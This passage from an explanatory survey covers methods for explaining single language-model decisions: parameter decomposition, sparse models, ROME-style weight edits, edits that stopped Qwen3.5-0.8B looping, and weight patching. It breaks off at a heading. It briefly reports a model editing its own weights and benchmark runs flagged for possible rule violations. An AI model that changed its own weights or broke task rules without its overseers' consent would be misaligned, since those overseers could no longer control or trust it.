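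*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method, SPD, that avoids all three. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts called subcomponents. It trains a function to predict how much of each subcomponent can be removed on a given input, instead of using gradients to decide which ones matter, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that APD could hardly handle, but the paper did not apply it to a language model.

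### Looking for the worst combination

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 67-million-parameter language model with a successor method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Its main addition is a search for the most damaging ablations.

1. Write every matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder, W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ, and keep the remainder Δ close to zero. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so features in superposition can each have their own. The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents across the 24 matrices, and 9,972 ended up in use.
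2. For every position in a text, predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent. A separate transformer makes these predictions from the model's activations. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays in full. If g is 0, any amount of it may go. If g is 0.3, at least 30% of it stays.
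4. Run the model with the masked matrices and penalize any difference from its original output. Do this once with random values of r, and once with values that gradient ascent has chosen to make the difference as large as possible.
5. Penalize every importance above zero, and charge extra for subcomponents that are important often. The extra charge encourages training to split up a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

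Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictions together. After training, the model needed an average of 205 subcomponents at each position, or 2.1% of those in use.

The invented weights a and b show what the masks achieve. When the output is 1 + a − b, both weights need an importance of 1, because the search could otherwise remove one and keep the other, which would change the output. When the output is min(1, a + b), only one of them needs an importance of 1, since the sum is then at least 1 whatever happens to the other. The penalty pushes the other's importance to 0. The method would therefore call one weight important and the other unimportant, and the choice between them would be arbitrary. A weight that is "unimportant" in this technical sense isn't needed for the output, but it may still have played a part in producing it.

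SPD's random masks are a weaker test because damaging combinations are rare among thousands of subcomponents, so random sampling misses most of them. After training a decomposition without the search, the researchers found ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

VPD withstands the search for only a limited number of steps. The damage is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. At 160 steps, the output bore little resemblance to the original.

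They think a better decomposition could withstand longer attacks, but they do not want one that withstands every attack. In a network with superposition, many inactive pieces each add a little noise, which normally averages out. An unlimited search could keep only the inactive pieces whose noise adds up, and so make a good explanation fail. How much searching an explanation should withstand is an open question.

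### Six pieces or 150?

The importances from training cover everything the model predicts at every position, so even a short sentence involves hundreds of subcomponents. To explain only the "her" in "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues held the subcomponents fixed and fitted new importances to this one prediction. The fit rewards a high probability of "her" after "lost" and penalizes every subcomponent it keeps. They ran the fit with and without the search for damaging ablations.

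Without the search, six subcomponents were left. Four make up the gender route described earlier, which runs through the first layer's MLP and the last layer's attention. The other two make up the verb route, which is in the third layer's MLP. With the search, 150 subcomponents were left, and their strongest routes were almost exactly these two.

The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun when the chosen subcomponents stay and the rest can be removed. The last row is for "The prince lost his crown", where the full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512.

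| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Others removed by random amounts | Others removed to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, for "her" | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, for "her" | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 160, for "his" | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six subcomponents are sufficient in the sense that the model still writes "her" when everything else is removed. With only these six, the model also completes "The lady lost" with "her".

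But the six subcomponents give "her" a higher probability than the full model they are supposed to explain, which is a reason for suspicion. The full model's probability is lower because some of its other subcomponents favour competing words, while others suppress those words. "Her" is the most likely word whether both groups are kept or removed, but its lead is larger when both are removed. If the search removes only the subcomponents that suppress the competing words, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005, and the search took only four steps to find such a combination. Removing random amounts of the other subcomponents doesn't reveal the problem. An account fitted using random ablations kept 14 subcomponents and failed in the same way.

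The short account also leaves out how information gets from "princess" to "lost". None of the six subcomponents belongs to a query or key matrix, so when the model runs on these six alone, all the attention scores are zero and the last layer spreads its attention evenly over the words. In the full model, subcomponents that are active on almost every text direct attention to the previous word, here "princess". The six subcomponents therefore produce the right answer in a somewhat different way from the full model.

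The longer account is more faithful but far less useful to a reader. Bushnaq and colleagues think all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since the fit would otherwise have dropped them, but they interpret only the strongest routes. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, because the search can still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

The links between subcomponents are less certain than the list of subcomponents. The researchers calculated the strength of each link by multiplying a gradient by an activation and an importance, which gives another first-order estimate. The graph shows roughly how strongly one subcomponent affected another, but not what it computed, and the graph alone isn't enough to work out the model's output.

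The fit that selected the 150 subcomponents rewarded predicting "her" over every other word in the vocabulary, not just over "his". Many of the 150 are therefore presumably needed to produce any pronoun, including "his". Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, from the company where four of the eight researchers work, describes them more narrowly as "required to predict her instead of his".

Removing the last subcomponent on the gender route, which is in the last layer, from the full model made "his" the top prediction. This earlier finding is better evidence about the choice between the two pronouns. The fitting procedure could also target the logit difference between "her" and "his", which would probably leave a shorter list.

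### "His" may be the default

The prince sentence partly checks which subcomponents are specific to gender. Of the 150 subcomponents for "her", 95 also appear at the same position among the 160 for "his". The shared subcomponents include the route that detects the verb, but not the one that carries female gender.

When the researchers fitted the prince sentence without the search, they again got six subcomponents in two routes. The four that start from "prince" are less specific than their female counterparts, since they are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. With only these six in place, the model wrote "his" for the princess sentence.

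Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts "his" unless something contradicts it. This would also explain why removing one female subcomponent was enough to produce "his". If they are right, the two decisions have different kinds of explanation, even though the sentences differ by one word. The model writes "her" because of a signal that "princess" triggers, but it might have written "his" with much less help from "prince". Two sentences are not enough to settle this, and an obvious next step would be to test subjects with no gender, such as "the person".

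### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues also studied how the model closes an angle bracket. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The fit with the search kept 158 subcomponents. The two with the largest direct effect on ">" are in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers. The researchers removed only these two from the full model.

| Removed from the full model | Probability of ">" |
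|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The fourth-layer subcomponent | 0.158 |
| The third-layer subcomponent | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

Removing both subcomponents lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 3.22, almost exactly the sum of the drops from removing each separately (1.86 and 1.32). So neither subcomponent is a backup for the other here, unlike a and b in min(1, a + b). The separate drops in probability add up to 0.693, more than the original probability of 0.547, but this is an effect of the probability scale rather than a sign of overlap.

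Removing the two subcomponents shifted probability from ">" to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. The model could apparently still detect that a bracket was open, but not which kind. This suggests that the two subcomponents are responsible for identifying the kind of bracket.

Information about the opening bracket has to reach the final position through attention. In the full model, removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at that position cut the probability of ">" to 0.015. But when the researchers made the same removal in the reduced model, which kept only the 158 subcomponents, the probability stayed at about 1.000. It fell to 0.021 only when they let the search choose what else to remove. An investigator who tested only the reduced model would have wrongly concluded that the second layer's attention didn't matter.

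A subcomponent can also be necessary for an output without explaining it. Removing all but one of the last layer's attention output subcomponents only lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the remaining one almost completely destroyed the prediction. The researchers think that this subcomponent mainly sets the usual size of the activations. The model would then need it for nearly any output, so it doesn't help to explain why the model chose ">" over ")".

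### Would a second decomposition find the same pieces?

Two investigators could easily produce different lists of subcomponents for the same "her". Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model several times with different seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical. It was 0.01 before training, so the agreement isn't accidental. The researchers suspect that a network has many equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

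The penalties also favour subcomponents that matter on few inputs. That suits the parts of a model that handle angle brackets or emoticons (the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand to change the emoticons the model writes), but it may suit other parts less well. If a larger model used some general form of reasoning in most of its answers, keeping that reasoning in a single subcomponent would be heavily penalised, and the reasoning would appear in the explanation of nearly every decision.

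### One matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), a method for larger models that needs less compute than VPD. ASPD learns many features in the residual stream, nearly all of them zero at any one position, and ties each feature to one rank-one piece of a weight matrix. The piece is switched on when its feature is active, and the pieces that are on must together reproduce the matrix's output. VPD compares the model's final predictions instead, so its training signal has to pass back through all the layers above the matrix.

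The largest model tested was Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. One of its matrices, the attention output matrix in layer 17, was decomposed into 36,864 pieces, about 32 of which were active at a time.

A judge model was used to test whether the pieces had a recognizable role. It was given four texts on which a piece was active and one text from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD. On the much smaller GPT-2 small, the figures were 68% and 37%.

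They also tested whether deleting pieces from the matrix could change one chosen feature of its output without disturbing the rest. The effects of ASPD's deletions were 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as the effects of deleting the same number of random pieces, and 11.1 times as concentrated when there were several target features. VPD's ratios were 0.9 and 0.8, slightly worse than random.

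This comparison may somewhat understate how well VPD works. Its developers say that the penalties and learning rates usually need tuning for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same VPD settings on all three of their models. When they tried adjusting one of the penalties automatically, their conclusions didn't change.

More importantly, ASPD drops two of VPD's requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original matrix, and training doesn't check that the inactive ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements after finding that they gave mixed or worse results. Without them, an inactive piece is only one that the method didn't use when reproducing the matrix's output, and the model's answer may still depend on the corresponding weights. Qwen also has 36 layers with several matrices each, so an account of one matrix leaves most of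 the computation behind a decision unexplained.

They completely decomposed only GPT-2 small, into 442,368 pieces across 72 matrices. They looked for the known mechanism that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Part of this mechanism is an attention head that attends to the repeated name so that later heads can avoid it. Deleting one matched pair of query and key pieces greatly weakened this attention. This is good evidence that the pair directs the head's attention, but doesn't by itself show that the model's choice of name depended on the pair.

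### Models trained to have few weights

The alternative is to train a model with nearly all its weights forced to zero, so that individual weights are easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied two such models in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. One was trained on Python code with about 99% of its weights at zero, and the other on simple stories with about 98%. They compared these with two ordinary (dense) models, Pythia-70m and one with the same architecture as the story model.

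They sampled weights from the MLPs, set each one to zero separately, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. They gave the passages for each weight to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions as candidate descriptions of when that weight matters. A function might return "true" whenever the current word is "import" or "from".

They then tested each description by putting the weight back only where its function returned "true". If CE₀ is the original model's average prediction error, ΔCE the increase from removing the weight everywhere, and CE_f the error with the weight restored in those places, then

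recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

Suppose removing a weight raises the error by 0.0004, and restoring it in the described places reduces the increase to 0.0001. Recovery is then 0.75, the lowest passing score. The researchers also restored the weight everywhere except in the described places, and this had to recover no more than 0.25. This condition and a rule that the function could be true at no more than half of all positions excluded descriptions that worked only because they were broad.

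| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of weights with a reliable description is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. A language model can find a plausible description for one in eight of Pythia's weights, but nearly all of those descriptions fail on new text.

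In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, each with its own description. For example, some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, a difference that a single label for the neuron would have hidden.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most descriptions use only the current word or its immediate neighbours, because the functions can't easily express anything that depends on meaning or a long stretch of text. More weights might pass with a richer set of descriptions.

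The method also starts by removing one weight at a time, so it would overlook a weight if others compensate for its removal. The effects are small, and even the "import" and "from" weight, whose description passed almost perfectly, changes the average prediction error by only 0.0004. To explain one output, an investigator would still have to find out which of the described weights acted together on that input.

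Sparse training has to happen before a model is released, so it doesn't help anyone who has already downloaded an ordinary model. For them, the relevant figure is probably closer to Pythia's 0.4%.

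## What does changing the weights prove?

A successful weight edit proves that changing those weights is enough to change the decision, but not that the decision came from them, because an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well. In late 2026, separate studies stopped the same small model from repeating itself by editing its middle layers, its last layer and its output end. All of these edits raised its maths scores, so a higher score can't show where the problem began.

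A counterfactual weight edit holds the input fixed, changes chosen weights and compares the outputs. Ablation is the special case that sets those weights to zero. Other edits can set weights to any value, so they can install behaviour the model never had. The effect on one input is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. An investigator should also test related decisions, which should change if the explanation is right, and unrelated ones, which should stay the same. If an edit targets the prediction of "her" after "The princess lost", a related input is "The lady lost" and an unrelated one is a formula with an open bracket.

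### Writing one association into a matrix

Much of this research goes back to ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats W, the second matrix of an MLP, as a store of associations. W maps a vector k, called a key (unrelated to the keys in attention), to a value Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

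Suppose someone wants a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME records the key k* that the weight matrix W receives at the end of "Eiffel Tower", then uses gradients to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome". The change Δ to the matrix must satisfy (W + Δ)k* = v*. This is equivalent to Δk* = r, where r = v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the current one.

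Many matrices satisfy this. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for keys kᵢ taken from ordinary text, so it minimizes

Σ |Δkᵢ|² = trace(Δ C Δᵀ), where C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

C is the covariance of the keys, apart from a constant factor and without subtracting the mean. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector λ of Lagrange multipliers for the condition, gives 2ΔC = λk*ᵀ. So Δ is some column vector times k*ᵀC⁻¹, and the condition Δk* = r determines that vector:

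Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The result is a rank-one matrix. To see it work, let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then r = (−1, 1), and

W + Δ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The new matrix returns (0, 1) for the edited key k*, as intended, but it also changes the output for any key that overlaps with k*. The key (0.8, 0.6) has a dot product of 0.8 with k*, so it gets 80% of the change. If that key belonged to another Paris landmark, the edit would move the output for that landmark most of the way from Paris to Rome.

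A different C can reduce this side effect, but doing so has a drawback. Suppose the key (0.8, 0.6) is so common in ordinary text that C is the identity plus 9 times the outer product of that key with itself.

| Key | Output before | Output after, C = identity | Output after, (0.8, 0.6) common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.61, 0.79) |
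| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −0.02) |

The common key now gets only 19% of the change, but the output for (0, 1), which the first edit did not change, is almost completely different. The formula has moved the damage from a common input to a rare one, so a test of side effects on typical text could easily miss it.

### An edit that works in the wrong place

This derivation doesn't depend on where the model stored the old fact. ROME optimizes v* until the model answers "Rome", and it can attempt this in any layer. Meng and colleagues chose middle layers because of a separate experiment, causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name, restored the original activations one place at a time, and looked for places where this brought back the right answer. Editing the MLPs in those layers worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

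Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect in a layer with the success of an edit in the same layer. They found almost no relationship, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little effect. Success depended heavily on which layer they edited, but adding the tracing results explained at most a few per cent more of the variation.

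Later results are mixed. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case where well-optimized edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. But in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues reported that edits to the parts that look up a fact held up better than other edits when prompts were reworded and were harder to undo with further training. Location may therefore matter more for how robust an edit is than for whether it works at first.

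The invented model from the earlier sections shows how to tell the two kinds of edit apart. Its attention head carries gender from "princess" or "prince" to "lost". One edit leaves the head unchanged and changes the output vector for "his" from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2), so any verb raises the score of "his" by 2. The other edit sets the head's value weights to zero.

| Logit difference, "her" minus "his" | "The princess lost" | "The prince lost" | Gap |
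|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.11 | −0.91 | 2.02 |
| Output vector for "his" changed | −0.89 | −2.91 | 2.02 |
| Head's value weights set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the output vector leaves the gap between the two sentences at 2.02, so the model still distinguishes princesses from princes exactly as before, even though it now writes "his" about the princess. Removing the head's values closes the gap, as expected if the head is the source of the distinction.

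### Why does Qwen3.5-0.8B repeat itself?

The same problem came up in 2026 with a real fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. In this thinking mode, with the sampling settings Takehi and colleagues used, the model often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens and only 7.9% were right. When Kundu ran the model again, every answer it finished was correct. Its low score was therefore mostly due to its failure to stop.

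Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's maths without training it. Astra could analyze the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not suggest a fix.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) used the released logs to explain the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It averaged the model's residual stream over each kind of text and took the difference between the averages. The loop direction u is this difference scaled to length 1.

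Astra then edited the MLP output matrices in layers 15 and 19, out of 24 layers numbered from 0. Each column w of such a matrix is what one neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. The edit changes a column to

w − α(uᵀw)u

For example, if u = (1, 0) and w = (2, 1), then α = 1 gives (0, 1), which has no component along u. Setting α = 6 gives (−10, 1), whose component along u is five times as large as w's, in the opposite direction. Astra tried several versions on practice problems.

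| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns in each layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The last version became the final edit. It covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model, and raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33.1%. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

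The α = 1 version is the best evidence about the cause. It only removes what the two layers were writing along u, and accuracy rose to 33%, while the random direction made little difference. So what these layers write along u does seem to help keep the loops going. The final edit is weaker evidence because it reverses that contribution, and a strong enough push away from looping might work even if the layers had played only a small part in it.

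The particular columns aren't special either. Barry used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to choose just 8 columns in each layer and decide how much to change them. With Astra's direction, this edit of 16,291 weights scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's own edit in the same test.

Wang and colleagues point out that Astra's edit amounts to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's activations along a fixed direction while it runs. Here the size of the push depends on how active the edited columns are. This doesn't make the edit less useful, but it means the result is about a direction in the residual stream, and many different weight changes can push activations along that direction.

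### Stopping the loops from the output end

Kundu gave the same job to Claude Opus 5.5, with the same model and sampling settings, and budgets of 10, 25 and 50 batches. Claude could also see average activations for looping and finished answers. In all three runs, it left layers 15 and 19 unchanged and made two changes near the output.

The first change was to the final norm, a set of weights that rescales the residual stream just before the model computes its logits. Multiplying these weights by s multiplies every logit by s. The model samples each token with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature, and

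exp(sz/T) = exp(z/(T/s))

Scaling the norm by 0.6 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, which makes the model's choices more random. The scaling also strengthens the sampling penalty on tokens the model has already used.

The second change made the model less likely to write "Wait", which began most of the repeated lines, and more likely to write the marker that ends its thinking. Kundu also tested the norm change by itself.

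| Version of the model | MATH-500 score | Reached the token limit | Ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 93.3% | 89.7% |
| Norm × 0.6 only | 22.1% | 76.9% | 27.7% |
| Norm × 0.68 only | 20.9% | 79.0% | 54.4% |
| Claude's edit, 10 batches | 51.4% | 39.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude's edit, 25 batches | 55.2% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude's edit, 50 batches | 58.1% | 32.7% | 7.1% |

The norm change accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Although it contains no information about loops, it breaks up exact repetition, but many of the answers still ramble until they reach the length limit.

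In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra repeat the task but barred it from editing the embeddings, the final norm or the output layer. In all three independent searches, Astra edited the MLP output matrix in layer 23, the last layer. MATH-500 scores rose by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The edit with the largest gain changed 1,023 weights, and the one with the smallest gain changed more than a million.

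Most of the loops can also be stopped without editing any weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52% with thinking mode off, its default setting. Turning thinking mode off only adds an empty block to the input where the reasoning would go. When Kundu raised the unedited model's temperature to 1.0, it scored 19.6%, close to the result of the equivalent norm change. Maier had already criticized the original study for not comparing the edit with simpler ways to stop the loops.

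### What the edits say about the cause

These results fit together if looping is a cycle. The repeated text changes the model's activations, the activations make another "Wait" the most likely next token, sampling at a low temperature nearly always picks that token, and the new "Wait" is added to the text. Breaking the cycle at any point stops the loop, so the fault may have no single location.

On this reading, Kundu's edits show that a gain of 40 points isn't enough to conclude that the loops begin in layers 15 and 19. They don't refute the original finding, since those layers may still help to drive the cycle. They also don't show that the loops begin at the output. Any decision to write "Wait" has to pass through the output, so lowering the logit of "Wait" would help wherever the preference for it came from.

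Claude considered removing an internal direction but decided against it because the difference between looping and finished answers also reflects how hard the problems were. This is a good objection to directions taken from a model's ordinary answers, but it applies less to Astra's pairs, in which both texts contain the same reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that short invented texts gave a substantially more effective direction than the model's real answers did. Barry's results show a smaller difference, 47.8% for a direction from real answers and 51.7% for Astra's.

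Astra and Claude also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but neither succeeded. Its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best in Takehi and colleagues' experiments and fell from 9.2% to 8.3% in Kundu's. This supports the view that the Qwen edits removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability.

All these scores are averages over hundreds of problems. To explain why one answer looped, someone would have to find where the repetition began and compare the logits of "Wait" and the end-of-thinking marker at that position, with and without the edit. Even that comparison would not explain why training produced a model that loops so easily.

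### Editing from an explanation

The editors in the Qwen studies mostly looked for whatever edits worked, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues used an explanation they already had to design one. In their decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, they had found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They set out to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

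They chose one of the six and kept v, the vector that determines when it is active, but replaced u, the vector it writes, with a multiple of the output direction for the letter "o". After the edit, the model gave "o" a much higher probability after the start of an emoticon.

To measure side effects, they compared the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon, and on all other text. They then did the same for a conventional method, which trains a small low-rank addition to the same matrix. Trained on 10 examples, the addition caused fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons, but more in the rest of the text. Trained on 947 examples, it caused fewer in both places.

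The hand edit is good evidence about v. If the subcomponent had also been active on ordinary colons, the model would have started writing "o" after those too. The edit is much weaker evidence about why the model used to write ")", because it replaced the original u with a vector that raises "o" almost by construction. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they cherry-picked the example, choosing emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them.

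### Repairing a fault with a known cause

Researchers can check an edit more strictly if they caused the fault themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) damaged a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger relative of the looping model. They overwrote eight rows of one MLP output matrix with random noise 200 times as large as the usual variation in that matrix. The damaged copy could solve almost nothing.

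The researchers then asked the undamaged model to repair the damaged copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted. It could run the copy and read its weights, but had no access to the original weights. It found the corrupted matrix and wrote new values into it, which raised the copy's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 0% to 33%. On six sets of image problems, the repaired copy recovered 83% of the original model's accuracy.

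Here the researchers knew the edit was in the right place. Rows that large should be fairly easy to spot, though, so subtler damage would be a harder test. The new values also differed from the original ones, so a repair can work, and be in the right matrix, without recovering what the weights used to do.

The model also edited its own undamaged weights to improve its maths. Fan and colleagues blocked changes to the embeddings, the final norm and the output layer, and any edit that merely rescaled a whole matrix. This rules out the temperature effect in Kundu's edits. They measured the results with a paired test, in which the original and edited models answer the same problems with the same seeds. If dᵢ is the change in the share of right answers on problem i, and there are m problems, then the estimated effect and its standard error are

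δ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ

SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

If four problems give changes of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean change δ is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.29, so a gain of 50 points on four problems would be weak evidence. Fan and colleagues tested on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each, and the best edit gained 6.6 points, well beyond what chance would explain. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit and kept its old weights.

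Pairing removes the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others. This gives much clearer evidence that the edit had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the edited weights caused the earlier mistakes.

### Blocked or missing?

A model may fail at a task because something blocks an ability it has, as in the looping Qwen, or because it never learned the ability. An editor needs to know which before deciding what to change. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a set of 42 tasks on reading, repairing and writing weights. In five of them, a model had to distinguish hard edits from edits that were impossible because the network lacked the necessary knowledge.

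The scores run from 0 to 1 and fall if an edit damages other abilities. A loss of 10 points on an unrelated test cuts the score by 20%.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognizing impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

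GPT-6.1 Sol did not attempt four of the repair tasks, so the two repair scores aren't directly comparable. Marasini and colleagues gave a score of zero to any run that their automatic checks flagged for a possible rule violation, which may make all the scores somewhat too low.

The repair tasks include small game-playing networks as well as language models. On the language models, no agent's repair came close to one fitted with gradients. The Claude models' scores for recognizing impossible edits were close to chance. So a model that can write a working network from scratch may still be unable to tell from the weights why another network fails.

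### Which controls would show a cause?

The most important control is a serious attempt to get the same result by editing somewhere else in the model. Editing along a random direction is a useful start, but it is a weak comparison because nobody has tuned that direction. A fairer test runs the same search, with the same number of attempts, on layers that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. If those edits also work, as they did for Qwen, a successful edit is no longer evidence for one location over another.

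It also helps to remove the supposed cause before trying to reverse it, and then to put it back. For Qwen, putting it back would mean adding the loop direction to answers that were going well. If those answers began to loop, and a random change of the same size didn't cause looping, the direction would be sufficient to start a loop as well as helping to sustain one. Starting a loop would be stronger evidence than stopping one, because many changes can interrupt repetition.

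An edit to the weights may also change a decision for mundane reasons, such as a change in temperature, answer length or the overall size of the activations. Researchers can test for these by making the mundane change alone, as Kundu did with the norm, and counting as evidence only the part of the edit's effect that this doesn't reproduce. An explanation of one decision should also pass the test with the princess and the prince, where the edit has to remove the model's sensitivity to the supposed cause as well as change its answer.

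An edit also has to work on inputs that weren't used to choose it. When Hu and colleagues used Astra to try to improve Qwen3.5-9B at maths, the best candidate edit raised the model's score by 29.69 points on a batch of practice problems. The same edit lowered its score by 0.35 points on MATH-500, where the unedited model already scored 97.70%.

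## Which weight changes from fine-tuning caused the decision?

When a fine-tuned model and its base model give different answers to the same input, the weight changes from fine-tuning account for the whole difference. Both models have the same architecture, so we can write their outputs as f(x; θ) for the base model and f(x; θ + Δθ) for the fine-tuned model, where Δθ is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. An investigator can add parts of Δθ to the base model's weights to see which ones produce the new answer. Groups of changes can reproduce much of what fine-tuning did, but single changes often do little, because many of them have an effect only in combination with changes elsewhere in the network.

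Having both the base and fine-tuned checkpoints makes a decision easier to investigate than having a single model. The base model provides an alternative value for every weight, so the investigator doesn't have to set weights to zero or invent new values. Fine-tuning also starts from the base weights, so a neuron normally stays in the same position and keeps most of its function, unlike in two models trained from different seeds.

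The comparison explains only the difference between the two models. If both write "her" after "The princess lost", Δθ can't explain why the fine-tuned model wrote "her" rather than "his". Both models must also receive exactly the same input. Chat software usually wraps a message in special formatting that base models aren't trained to handle, and if only one model receives it, the comparison mixes the effect of the formatting with the effect of the weight changes.

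### Copying weights from one checkpoint into another

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, describe the basic procedure.

1. Choose a component, such as an attention head or a neuron.
2. Copy its weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and leave all other weights alone.
3. Run the patched model on the same input.
4. Calculate how much of the gap between the two original models the patch has closed.

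If F is the quantity to explain, such as the logit difference, then

share recovered = (F(patched) − F(base)) / (F(fine-tuned) − F(base))

For example, if F is −1 in the base model, 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.5 in the patched model, the patch recovers 1.5/3, or 50%.

Sun and colleagues copy all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, but only the query and output weights of an attention head. In many recent models, several heads share key and value weights, so copying these for one head would alter the others too. A head can therefore get a low score even if fine-tuning made an important change to its key or value weights.

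There is also a first-order version, which needs only the gradients of the base model:

share recovered ≈ Σ Δθₚ (∂F/∂θₚ) / (F(fine-tuned) − F(base))

The sum runs over every weight p in the component. The formula is the earlier estimate for removing a weight, with Δθₚ in place of −w. It is useful for making a shortlist because patching every neuron separately takes too long in a large model. But when Sun and colleagues compared the estimate with patching, the lists of the top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80% in a 3-billion-parameter model and by only 49% in a 13-billion-parameter one. For the top 20 heads, the overlap was about two-thirds at every size.

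### Changes that only work together

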